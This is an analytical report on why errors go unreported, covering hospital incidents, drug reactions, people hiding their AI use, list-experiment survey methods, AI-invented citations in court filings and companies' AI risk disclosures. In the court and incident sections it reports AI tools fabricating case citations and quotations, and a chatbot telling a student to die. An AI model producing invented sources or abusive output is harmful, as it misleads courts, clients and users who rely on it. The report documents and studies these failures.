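Surveys of clinicians find considerable fear of reporting errors, though the level varies widely. In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of 211 staff, 60.7% agreed that they did not want to get into trouble and 59.2% that they worried about legal action. A third said they lacked the time to fill in the form, and a third also said they never received feedback. Three in ten thought reporting did little to improve the quality of care.

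Junior doctors in Japan gave very different answers when asked about barriers to reporting incidents. The *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* had about 5,800 respondents, of whom 45.1% cited the time it takes to report and 32.5% said they did not know the criteria. Only 13.4% cited the mental burden, 6.6% thought nothing would improve and 6.3% expected punishment. Residents who had never filed a report were more likely to be unsure of the criteria, while those who had filed one were more likely to cite the time.

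The gap between the two surveys may be real, since they covered different professions and countries, but the questions may also have contributed to it. Almost anyone can agree with the statement "I don't want to get into trouble", including people who report every error they make, so agreement may overstate how often fear prevents reporting. Respondents who were really embarrassed may instead say they were too busy, because that is a respectable reason for not reporting. This is an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to answer questions in a way that makes one look good.

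Other research suggests that the motives occur together. *Critical Incident Disclosing Behaviors and Associated Factors among Nurses*, a study of Ethiopian hospitals, found that nurses who described a culture of shame or blame had 0.27 times the odds of reporting incidents that other nurses had, after adjusting for other factors. The figure was also 0.27 for nurses who feared legal penalties, and 0.29 for those who said they got no feedback, so fear and futility were about equally associated with not reporting. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* summarises focus groups with 52 staff at a mental health provider in England. They named time as the biggest barrier, but they were also frustrated that so little learning followed, and many believed that the main purpose of reports was to assign blame.

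People also fail to report when they are the ones at risk. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses*, surveyed 872 nurses at a Chinese hospital for infectious diseases about needle injuries and other contact with patients' blood. Reporting can get a nurse prompt treatment to prevent HIV or hepatitis B, yet the nurses had left 373 of 747 exposures unreported. Nurses who knew little or nothing about the reporting procedure were 56% more likely to have left an exposure unreported, after adjustment for other factors. Of the nurses with at least one unreported exposure, 48.3% had received none of five follow-up services, such as blood tests or counselling, during the year, compared with 0.6% of those who had reported every exposure. The study could not establish which nurses had needed these services.

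Clinicians cannot explain in a survey why they did not report an error they never noticed, so their accounts leave out non-recognition. Managers' accounts probably understate fear and shame. The percentages from the two kinds of study therefore cannot be combined into a single ranking of causes. The most likely explanation is that staff do not recognise most of the harm that goes unreported in hospitals, and that fear, shame, workload and a sense that reporting is futile all reduce reporting of the mistakes they do recognise.

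### Unreported drug reactions

The gap can be even larger when clinicians have to report to someone outside their workplace. Health authorities rely on doctors, and increasingly on patients, to tell them about suspected side effects of medicines. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir published a systematic review of 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many of these reactions went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?* *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* explains that the estimates came from comparing reported reactions with those found through monitoring in hospitals and general practices.

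Multiplying the number of reports by about 17, as a median under-reporting rate of 94% implies, could give a badly wrong estimate for any particular drug or reaction. The same review of hospital practice describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. The correction factor would be 25 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. A single hospital with an interest in the subject is not typical of a country, but the difference shows how much reporting can vary even for conditions that any doctor would take seriously.

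No newer overall estimate seems to have replaced the 94%. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in June 2026, cites another estimate from 2006, that 5–10% of reactions are reported. It describes the extent of underreporting as unknown and says it may differ between drugs and between serious and minor reactions.

Trends in these reports are hard to interpret too. The number of reports in the European Union's database has grown, and the German study attributes this mainly to non-serious reactions reported by patients and other non-professionals after the law changed in 2012. In the United States, reports of serious reactions rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions grew. Greater exposure can explain only part of that rise, and the rest could reflect more dangerous drugs, sicker patients or more diligent reporting.

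### When a high count is a good sign

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher who studies teams, examined medication errors in eight hospital units in her 1996 paper *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She had expected units with better leadership and working relationships to make fewer errors, but the units that scored higher on these measures had higher rates of detected errors.

Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more open about their errors rather than making more of them. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and interviewed staff. In some units people talked freely about mistakes, and in others they hid them for fear of blame. The more open units tended to have more detected errors.

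Ranking such units by reported errors could send inspectors to the wrong one. Eight units are too few to show how often this happens, and Edmondson could not observe the true number of errors. Her finding does suggest that punishing staff for a rising count may only teach them to stop reporting. But a high count is not reassuring in itself, since a unit can report errors openly and still be dangerous.

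Tang and colleagues examined part of this question more directly by asking each nurse how many exposures they had had and how many they had reported. Nurses who rated the hospital's safety climate one standard deviation higher were 23% less likely to have left an exposure unreported, after adjustment for factors such as age and night shifts. However, the study covers one hospital at one time, so the effect may run in the other direction, with good treatment after an earlier report improving a nurse's view of the climate.

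### What carries over to AI

Much of this probably applies to AI failures. Users may dismiss a chatbot's errors as normal, as hospital staff did with side effects, and so never think to report them. A company that publishes many failures of its own products may be more open than its competitors and no less safe. If reporting varies as much for AI failures as it does for drug reactions, no single multiplier will correct the AI incident databases for underreporting.

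The method of measurement is much harder to transfer to AI. The inspector general could compare two sources because hospitals must keep medical records, the inspector general's office could obtain them, and the same record usually showed both the treatment and what happened to the patient afterwards. A private conversation with a chatbot often leaves a record that only the user and the provider can see. OpenAI could estimate how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning because it holds their conversations, but outside researchers had to work from the figure it chose to publish.

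Access to chat logs would solve only part of the problem, because logs contain the chatbot's answer but seldom show what the user did with it. In the consultant's case, the chatbot's provider has a record of the invented growth rate, while the employer and the client have the two versions of the report. A reviewer would need both sets of records to establish that the error reached a client and that somebody corrected it in time. Hospital records do include the outcome, but may not show that an AI system influenced the treatment.

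Researchers could use something close to the hospital method where AI output ends up in documents that outsiders can obtain. For example, they could draw a random sample of court filings, check every citation, and see how many of the invented ones appear in the AI Incident Database. They would find errors that no judge or opposing lawyer had noticed, but they would still have to work out which came from AI.

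## Do people hide their use of AI, and can surveys detect it?

A reader usually cannot tell from an invented citation in a court filing whether a chatbot or a person made it up. Often the only way to find out is to ask whoever wrote the filing, who may not admit to using AI.

Hidden use of AI biases the evidence on harm even when the use is harmless. It causes misattribution, because people cannot blame a chatbot they do not know was used. It also makes the number of users look smaller than it is, which inflates the apparent failure rate. Suppose 90 of 1,000 students report a mistake caused by AI. If 600 students admit to using AI, the rate appears to be 15 per 100 users, but if 900 actually use it, the rate is 10 per 100.

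### The cost of admitting it

People have some reason to hide their use of AI. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. The researchers registered their methods and hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select only favourable results.

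*People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments on how people judge AI use at work. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used. In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as the laziest and least competent, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

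The other two experiments found limits to the penalty. In the first, 1,718 people chose between job candidates and earned more if their choice performed well. Those who did not use AI tended to avoid candidates who used it daily, while frequent AI users preferred them. In the last experiment, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, such as writing personalised emails, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to those tasks. All the participants were judging strangers, so a manager who has worked with someone for years may react differently.

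Other researchers found a penalty even where AI is an obvious tool for the job. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same computer code, and those who believed its author had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. This seems to conflict with the result for digital tasks, but participants in the two studies answered different questions. A manager filling a post may care only whether the work will be good, while an engineer rating a colleague's skill has to guess how much of the code was the colleague's own. Patients may make a similar judgement. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people rated fictitious family doctors who advertised their use of AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never used it.

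The penalty persisted in 2026. That spring the software company Atlassian showed 961 US office workers the same email from the same imaginary colleague, in some cases with a note that AI had helped. The note made participants 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project. Atlassian also reports that they rated AI users "10x lazier", but it does not give the underlying ratings, so the size of the effect is unclear. The laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants whose own teams celebrated AI use. However, Atlassian could not assign people to such teams at random, so creating the same culture elsewhere might not have the same result.

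Some workers respond to the stigma by using AI less. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when they knew an evaluator would see only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when they knew the evaluator would also see how often they switched. The second group was also less accurate (76.4% compared with 79.1%). Telling workers that the evaluator knew about their strong track records made no difference.

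The freelancers held back from following the AI even though the evaluator was told to consider only how accurate they were likely to be on the same AI-assisted task. Their later ratings of one another suggest that they were right to worry. Almog had returning workers rate each other, with pay that depended on the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They marked people down slightly more for following the AI three extra times than for getting one answer wrong. An employer who starts logging AI use to trace errors could therefore make the work less accurate.

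Shame is hard to separate from fear of punishment. *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (Du and He, 2026) surveyed 1,346 Chinese university students and found that those who worried more about what others would think of them intended more strongly to hide their AI use. That worry was linked about equally to seeing AI use as frowned upon and to seeing it as risky, with academic penalties among the risks. The study measured intentions at a single point in time, so it cannot show that fear caused students to hide their AI use.

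### What students say about themselves and their peers

If people hide their AI use from colleagues and teachers, they may hide it from researchers too. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but their figure for their peers was about 90%. The two figures should be close, because the students and their peers are the same population, as the University of Chicago points out in its account of the study. Asking about peers is a simple form of indirect questioning, a group of survey methods that estimate how common a behaviour is without any respondent admitting to it. It assumes that people are franker about others than about themselves.

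The gap between how many students say they use AI and how many think the average student does is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. According to the education news site The Hechinger Report, 90% of the students said they believed that the average student used AI. If 60% of students use AI, a typical student does use it, so every respondent could have said so correctly without anyone lying about their own use.

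In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), co-author Alex Imas says that students most often report using AI zero to one day a week and typically estimate that their peers use it four to five days. Shame could lead students to understate their own use, but they could also be overestimating their peers' use because they hear constant talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops. The Hechinger Report notes that students also tend to overestimate how much their peers drink.

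The researchers asked 98 other undergraduates what might explain the gap. Most mentioned shame or the fear of seeming unable to do the work. Their answers are good evidence that the stigma exists, but they can't rule out that students overestimate their peers' AI use, because students who do so wouldn't know it. Imas believes the true share of users is close to 90%, partly from seeing ChatGPT on students' screens during class, but accepts that only records of actual use could settle the question. Few students had a reason to claim falsely that they used AI, so the true share is probably at least 60%, but the survey does not show how much higher it is.

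### List experiments

A list experiment asks people about themselves, so they do not have to guess about others. Suppose researchers randomly divide workers into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I travel to work by train", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I have used an AI tool that my employer forbids". If the average count is 1.8 in the first group and 2.3 in the second, the extra 0.5 must come from the sensitive statement, so it is true of about 50% of workers. A worker who reports a count of two or three has not admitted to using a forbidden tool, because the count does not show which statements are true.

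The method works only if the two groups are alike, which random assignment should ensure. The sensitive statement must also not change how people respond to the others, and people must count it when it applies to them. Someone to whom every statement applies may leave it out, because the maximum count would reveal that it applies. Researchers therefore include one harmless statement that is true of almost everyone and another that is true of almost no one.

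Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023 using a list experiment, which asks people how many statements apply to them but not which ones. Students who saw only four harmless statements reported an average of 1.821, while those whose list also included using ChatGPT to cheat in assignments or tests reported an average of 2.058. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated this way. When asked directly, 9.6% of the first group admitted it.

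The paper calls this "almost threefold", although the ratio is closer to 2.5, and either number implies more precision than the data allow. The harmless statements add a lot of random variation to the counts, so the 23.7% has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 if the same students had all answered a direct question truthfully. The gap between the two methods could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 28 points. Estimates for smaller groups are even less reliable. The figures for female students in their first two years imply an impossible cheating rate of about minus 10%.

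The same study found no gap when it asked about future cheating, with about 22% of students intending to cheat with ChatGPT whichever method the researchers used. One likely reason is that universities punish cheating but not planning to cheat. This university could expel repeat offenders, and the survey reached students through their schools' internal systems, which may have made them doubt that it was anonymous.

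A more recent and more precise study found little sign of concealment. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on the platform Prolific. They asked 504 directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The other 1,996 each answered two lists, one of which contained the sensitive statement. This double list makes the estimate more precise because every respondent contributes to it twice.

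| | Asked directly | List experiment | 95% confidence interval for the list estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese students who had cheated with ChatGPT | 9.6% | 23.7% | 10–37% |
| Vietnamese students who intended to | 22.5% | 21.6% | 8–35% |
| Prolific workers who had used AI on a study | 11.3% | 14.2% | 10–19% |

The difference of about three points among Prolific workers was not statistically significant. Admitting AI use was less risky for them than for the Vietnamese students, since the question did not ask whether the study's rules had allowed AI. How much people conceal in a survey probably depends on how much an admission could harm them, so researchers should not apply a correction factor from one setting to another.

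### What the chat logs showed

Sehgal and colleagues also had records of what people had done, which most surveys lack. A separate group of 408 Prolific workers donated their ChatGPT histories and their records of completed studies. The researchers matched the two sets of records by time and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer. By this measure, 68.4% had used it on a study at least once, compared with 14.2% in the list experiment.

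Part of the difference arises because everyone in the donor group used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of survey respondents. But if 68.4% of the survey's weekly users had also used it on a study, they alone would make up 43% of the whole sample (0.63 × 0.684), three times the list estimate.

Sehgal and colleagues did not test what explains the rest. Some people may have lied even in the list experiment. Others may have forgotten, since the donors had completed about 1,750 studies each on average and had used AI for only 1% of all their submissions. Someone who once asked ChatGPT about a single question may not think of that as using AI to complete a study. The language model's mistakes could also matter a great deal, because a worker who never used AI would be counted as a user if the model wrongly classed just one of their studies as AI-assisted. A human coder agreed with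 the model on 88 of 100 sampled tasks. The researchers may also have undercounted AI use, because they could not see any use of other chatbots, which three quarters of the donors also used.

List experiments cannot correct for forgetting or differences in definition. They protect people who know that a statement is true of them but would rather not say so. People who believe the statement is false will leave it out of their count however safe they feel. A small gap between direct and indirect answers is therefore evidence against deliberate concealment, but the behaviour may still be much more common than either answer suggests.

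### Randomised response

Another method, randomised response, uses chance to conceal whether any one respondent has broken the rules. Each respondent spins a spinner that the researcher cannot see. With probability *p* it lands on "I have used AI in a way my employer forbids", and otherwise it lands on "I have not used AI in a way my employer forbids". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. Someone who broke the rules and someone who did not could both answer "true", but the researcher knows *p* and can use all the answers to estimate how many respondents broke the rules.

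Let π be the share of people who have broken the rules and λ the share who say "yes". A rule-breaker says "yes" with probability *p*, and anyone else says "yes" with probability 1 − *p*, so

λ = *p*π + (1 − *p*)(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (λ + *p* − 1)/(2*p* − 1)

If *p* is 0.7 and 42% say "yes", then π is (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/(1.4 − 1), or 30%. Half of those who say "yes" would then have broken the rules, so a "yes" is only weak evidence that any one person did.

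The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a direct question that everyone answers truthfully. Researchers would need about seven times as many people to match the direct question's precision. Moving *p* closer to 0.5 protects people better but adds noise, and at exactly 0.5 the answers contain no information.

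A larger sample cannot correct for dishonest answers, though. If 30% of people broke the rule and a third of them deny it when asked directly, the survey's estimate will be 20%. Randomised response is worth the extra noise when researchers expect concealment on that scale. It makes less sense if the bias is only a few points, as it may have been among the Prolific workers.

Respondents also have to follow unfamiliar instructions. Some people who have never broken a rule say "no" whatever the spinner shows, because they dislike giving an answer that could make them look guilty. If such people made up one in ten respondents, the share of "yes" answers would fall from 42% to 39%, and the estimate from 30% to 22.5%. Imas argues in the Chicago Booth Review podcast that a randomising device helps people who fear what others will think, but works less well for people who do not want to admit something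 to themselves.

### What workplace surveys found in 2026

Most figures on hidden AI use at work come from surveys that ask workers directly and are commissioned by companies that sell software to employers. The *Shadow AI Report* (2026) from PagerDuty, which sells software for managing business operations, found that 33% of office workers who had used AI for their jobs said they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and only 29% said they would not hide it at all. The survey covered 1,250 office professionals in four countries, all in non-IT roles at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Two thirds of them had used unauthorised AI tools at work.

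Atlassian found much more openness at about the same time. In its survey of 1,006 US office workers, 94% said they used AI at work, and nearly 80% described themselves as entirely open about it with managers and peers. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because PagerDuty asked what people would do, and a worker who has never hidden their AI use might still see reasons to hide it in some circumstances. Some of PagerDuty's respondents had also been using tools without permission. Atlassian's respondents may have overstated their openness, since most people like to describe themselves as open.

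The stigma may be fading. Imas predicted in 2025 that shame about AI would not last long, much as nobody is now ashamed of using a calculator. In WalkMe's surveys, the share of workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell, which would fit with fading stigma. The share who admitted pretending in meetings to know about AI also fell, from 45.2% in 2025 to 28.3% in 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Workers are lying less about AI*).

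It is less clear that the WalkMe surveys measured concealment. Lichtenberg (2025) reported that 48.8% of employees in the 2025 survey had hidden their AI use to avoid judgement. The 2026 article reports that 48.7% in 2025 had passed off AI work as their own. These nearly identical figures may come from one question that the company has described in two ways. A worker can pass off AI output as their own to get credit, without being ashamed of using AI. The 2026 sample also included only people who use AI at work, so it does not represent US workers in general.

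Some workers now have reason to exaggerate their AI skills or use. In a survey by the company GCheck, 63% of respondents said they had lied about or overstated their AI skills, and 40% said they spoke confidently about AI in meetings so as not to seem behind. Someone who exaggerates their skills could still hide that a chatbot wrote their report. But where an employer rewards AI use, staff may claim to use it more than they do. Surveys can therefore overstate AI use as well as understate it.

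### From hidden use to hidden failure

All these studies concern hidden use, which is a poor guide to hidden failure. People who are open about using AI may still conceal an embarrassing mistake. Others may admit the mistake but hide the AI's part in it, saying only "I got the number wrong". The employer would then log the failure under the wrong cause.

The closest surveys do not measure concealed failures. HRD's *Workers’ AI errors proving costly to employers* describes a January 2026 poll of 1,146 US managers, 70% of whom had seen at least one AI-related error in the past year by someone who reported to them. The poll could only capture errors that managers knew about. In Writer's survey, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour, and HRreview adds that they feared retaliation. But the survey measured how employees felt about reporting, and some who felt unsafe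 may never have had anything to report. Even a mistake that a worker openly blames on AI may not be an AI-assisted failure. In the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), a survey of 6,000 office workers, 28% said they blamed their own mistakes on AI.

A list experiment could measure hidden failure directly. Each person would say how many of these statements were true of the past 12 months:

- I took part in a video call for work.
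- I worked on a public holiday.
- I moved to a different employer.
- I found an error from an AI tool in work I had already handed over, and did not tell my employer.

The first statement would be true of most office workers and the third of few, so respondents would rarely count none or all of the statements as true. The consultant with the made-up growth rate would count the fourth as true. A comparison group would see only the first three.

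The result would mean little without two more versions of the fourth statement, each shown to a separate group. One would cover any such error the person had found, whether or not they reported it. If that was true of 40% of workers and the original statement was true of 25%, then more than 60% of those who had found an AI error had kept at least one to themselves. The other version would cover errors the person had made without AI. People also hide mistakes they make at work without AI, so only this comparison would show whether AI makes them more likely to do so.

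Such a survey is feasible. Sehgal and colleagues used a double list with about 2,000 people and got an estimate accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points, so three statements would need roughly 6,000 people for the same precision. Comparisons between the statements would be less precise, and the survey could miss a small difference between AI errors and other errors.

The survey would count people, not failures, so a worker who had hidden ten errors would count the same as a worker who had hidden one. It would also miss every error that nobody noticed.

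## Does fear of liability keep AI failures out of the record?

A worker may hide an AI error for reasons other than shame. If the consultant's firm bans chatbots, admitting to the invented growth rate means admitting to breaking the ban, and the client may want its money back. Liability here means any formal penalty or cost that an admission can bring, such as dismissal, a fine or a lawsuit. It also affects organisations, which take legal advice about what to admit. The social penalty for using AI doesn't affect them in the same way, because organisations don't feel embarrassment.

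Shame and fear of liability need different remedies. A promise of anonymity may be enough to get a report from a worker who fears looking foolish, but an anonymous report can still become evidence against the employer.

### How liability discourages disclosure

Workplace discipline is the most immediate threat to individuals. Two thirds of the office workers in PagerDuty's survey had used AI tools without authorisation, so many of them could not report an AI error without also admitting to unauthorised use. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) mentions a reporter who lost their job for publishing quotes that an AI system had made up.

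Clients can also sue professionals such as lawyers and accountants for malpractice, meaning careless work. A written admission helps the client prove the case, and a client who never learns of the error is unlikely to sue. Insurance can give professionals another reason not to disclose errors, because claims may raise premiums and liability policies commonly forbid policyholders to admit fault without the insurer's consent. The insurer may then know about a failure that the client never learns of and no public database records.

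Companies worry about what their own records might reveal, because in US lawsuits each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Attorney–client privilege exempts confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, so companies have a reason to have lawyers run their internal investigations. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still ask for chat logs or question an engineer under oath. But the analysis of why the system failed, which other developers could learn from, may stay confidential.

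A settlement can end a case before any court decides whether AI caused the harm, and a confidentiality clause can stop the victim from discussing it. If the victim has already sued, the complaint usually remains public, but a claim settled before a lawsuit may leave no public trace.

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, believes liability explains why companies contribute so little to it. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that the companies best able to explain AI failures are also the most reluctant to document them, because plaintiffs could obtain the documents. The legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome.

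Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as complaints, bug reports and flagged flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm. McGregor recommends that in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This could make products safer, but outsiders might see only the new requirement, not the failure that prompted it. McGregor knows the field well, but bases this explanation on experience and does not measure how many failures go undocumented.

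### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a useful test case because AI errors in them can be discovered even if the lawyer responsible does not admit them. Opposing lawyers have an interest in finding mistakes, judges and their staff can look up every cited case, and an invented one is easy to recognise once somebody searches for it.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has tracked such cases since April 2025. His database mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives the total as 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026.

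A lawyer can try to conceal AI's part in an error even in court. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit disciplined two immigration lawyers whose opening brief cited two cases that did not exist. The government's lawyers had not pointed this out, but one of the immigration lawyers noticed it while preparing for the hearing. His colleague asked the court to replace the two citations, calling them typographical errors. At the hearing, the lawyer who had noticed the problem denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded under further questioning that it was possible.

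A law graduate without a licence had drafted the brief, and no licensed lawyer at the firm had read the cases it cited. The two lawyers eventually accepted that AI was probably the source, but said they had not suspected it earlier because the firm prohibited its use. The court did not believe them, because no plausible typing error could have produced the invented citations. If the court had believed them, the failure would have been recorded as a clerical mistake. A ban on AI can encourage this kind of misattribution by giving staff a reason to hide their use of it and managers an excuse not to suspect it.

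The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They must also disclose any use of AI in their filings there for two years, according to the ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The AI Incident Database added the case a month after the court's order and more than eight months after the hearing.

A lawyer was similarly evasive before a second appeals court. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, describes a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Asked to explain, the lawyer said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the court asked directly about AI, she admitted using it but said it was only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges did not find this credible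 and fined her $2,500.

### Does it pay a lawyer to confess?

Both courts indicated that honesty could have reduced the penalty. The Ninth Circuit wrote that lesser sanctions "may have been warranted" if the two lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The court in *Fletcher* thought it would likely have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. But both statements are hypothetical, and the judges wanted to encourage candour.

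A Delaware case offers some evidence that courts may be more lenient with lawyers who accept blame. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third had taken responsibility for the errors. He had also received the filing at the last minute, so his candour may not have been the only reason for leniency.

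The Ninth Circuit told lawyers that there is "no upside" to denying the use of AI. That is sound advice once a judge has started asking, but a lawyer who discovers an error before anyone else may save money by staying silent. If confessing costs $1,000 and being caught hiding the error costs $5,000, a lawyer who cared only about money would stay silent unless the chance of being caught was above 20%. Leniency for those who confess therefore works best where errors are likely to be discovered. We can't tell from court decisions how often lawyers hide errors successfully, because the decisions include only those who were caught.

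Opponents don't always check citations either. According to *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a California appeals court refused to make a sanctioned lawyer pay the other side, which had not alerted the court to the invented citations. In a Mississippi fee dispute described by the law firm Steptoe, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, and the judge removed all four lawyers from the case. Opponents who do check can sometimes recover their costs. A New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

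### What the court count can and cannot show

The number of new cases fell during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Lower use of AI is unlikely to explain it, at least among young lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates, who are law students working at firms, used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

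But the errors may also have become harder to catch. The Ninth Circuit warns that AI tools misdescribe real cases, and that lawyers and judges are more likely to miss these errors than invented cases, because catching them requires reading the source closely. A drop in the count could reflect fewer errors, subtler errors or both.

Coverage also varies between countries. More than 1,100 of the roughly 1,600 cases that Steptoe found in the database in June 2026 came from US courts, and Charlotin says that US court information is easier to obtain. A separate British tracker reached 100 cases in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*), so the two collections cannot be compared directly.

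Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." That may be a fair judgement about invented citations in court, but it is weak evidence about the memos and contracts that make up much of a lawyer's other work, which no opponent has a reason to check when they are written. A client may rely on a faulty memo for years, and a badly drafted clause may matter only if the parties end up in a dispute. Even if memos and filings contained invented citations equally often, if half of the errors in filings reached the record but only one in a hundred of those in memos did, filings would look 50 times as error-prone.

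The real error rate in memos could be higher or lower than in filings. Research from March 2026, described by Axios, found that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. If lawyers behave the same way, unchecked documents will contain more mistakes. On the other hand, most of the people in Charlotin's database are not lawyers. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) counts 803 people representing themselves, 509 lawyers and 16 judges in the 1,345 cases as of April 2026. People without legal training may be more likely to trust an invented case, and they seldom write memos for clients.

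The court count also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Tests of the tools cannot supply that rate, mainly because they do not show how many errors remain after a lawyer has checked the work. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation, run in 2024, in which specialised legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, though the tools may have improved since.

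### What companies tell investors

Liability can encourage listed companies both to disclose and to withhold information about AI failures. They have to tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and they can face legal action for misleading statements. But a detailed account of an AI failure could help people harmed by the failure to sue.

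*Whose Risks Count?*, a study from November 2026, compares AI incidents with the risks companies disclosed in their filings. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the three main databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company's filings covered that type of risk before the incident, and whether its next periodic filing did. In that later filing, a report of the incident itself also counted as disclosure.

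Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the type of risk involved in the first incident both before and after it happened, but did not cover the type involved in the second at either time.

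| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The method favors companies, because it counts a general warning about a type of risk as disclosure even if the company never mentions the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). The 50% figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. With seven broad categories, 42% of incidents were undisclosed, and 26% were still undisclosed when a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure.

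The study found that companies most often left out risks of harms that rarely give any individual a legal claim, which suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the main reason for leaving a risk out. Companies had not disclosed the risk in 98% of cases involving harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. The figure was between 55% and 64% for privacy violations, discrimination and some other harms to identifiable people, and 33% for system failures, which include false output and security flaws. The researchers conclude that companies mostly disclose risks that could cost them money.

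Fear of liability could still produce both of the study's main results, more warnings about costly risks and very few reports of actual incidents. A general warning can protect a company against investors who later say it misled them, without the company admitting that anything has gone wrong. A report of a specific failure offers less protection and gives more help to the people harmed. But the study examined only what companies disclosed, so it can't establish their motives, and some incidents may have been too small to matter to investors in a company of Alphabet's size.

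The share of incidents with no matching warning fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more open, or they may have added standard wording about AI. After guidance from the US securities regulator in 2011, companies began to disclose cybersecurity risks, even those that were not especially exposed, and the warnings predicted later breaches less well. The study also excludes private companies, and 6,771 of the original 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the regulator.

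*Whose Risks Count?* cites research by Jiang and colleagues in which share prices reacted less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. A company worried about its share price therefore has a reason to warn of risks in advance, though not necessarily to report a failure that nobody else has noticed.

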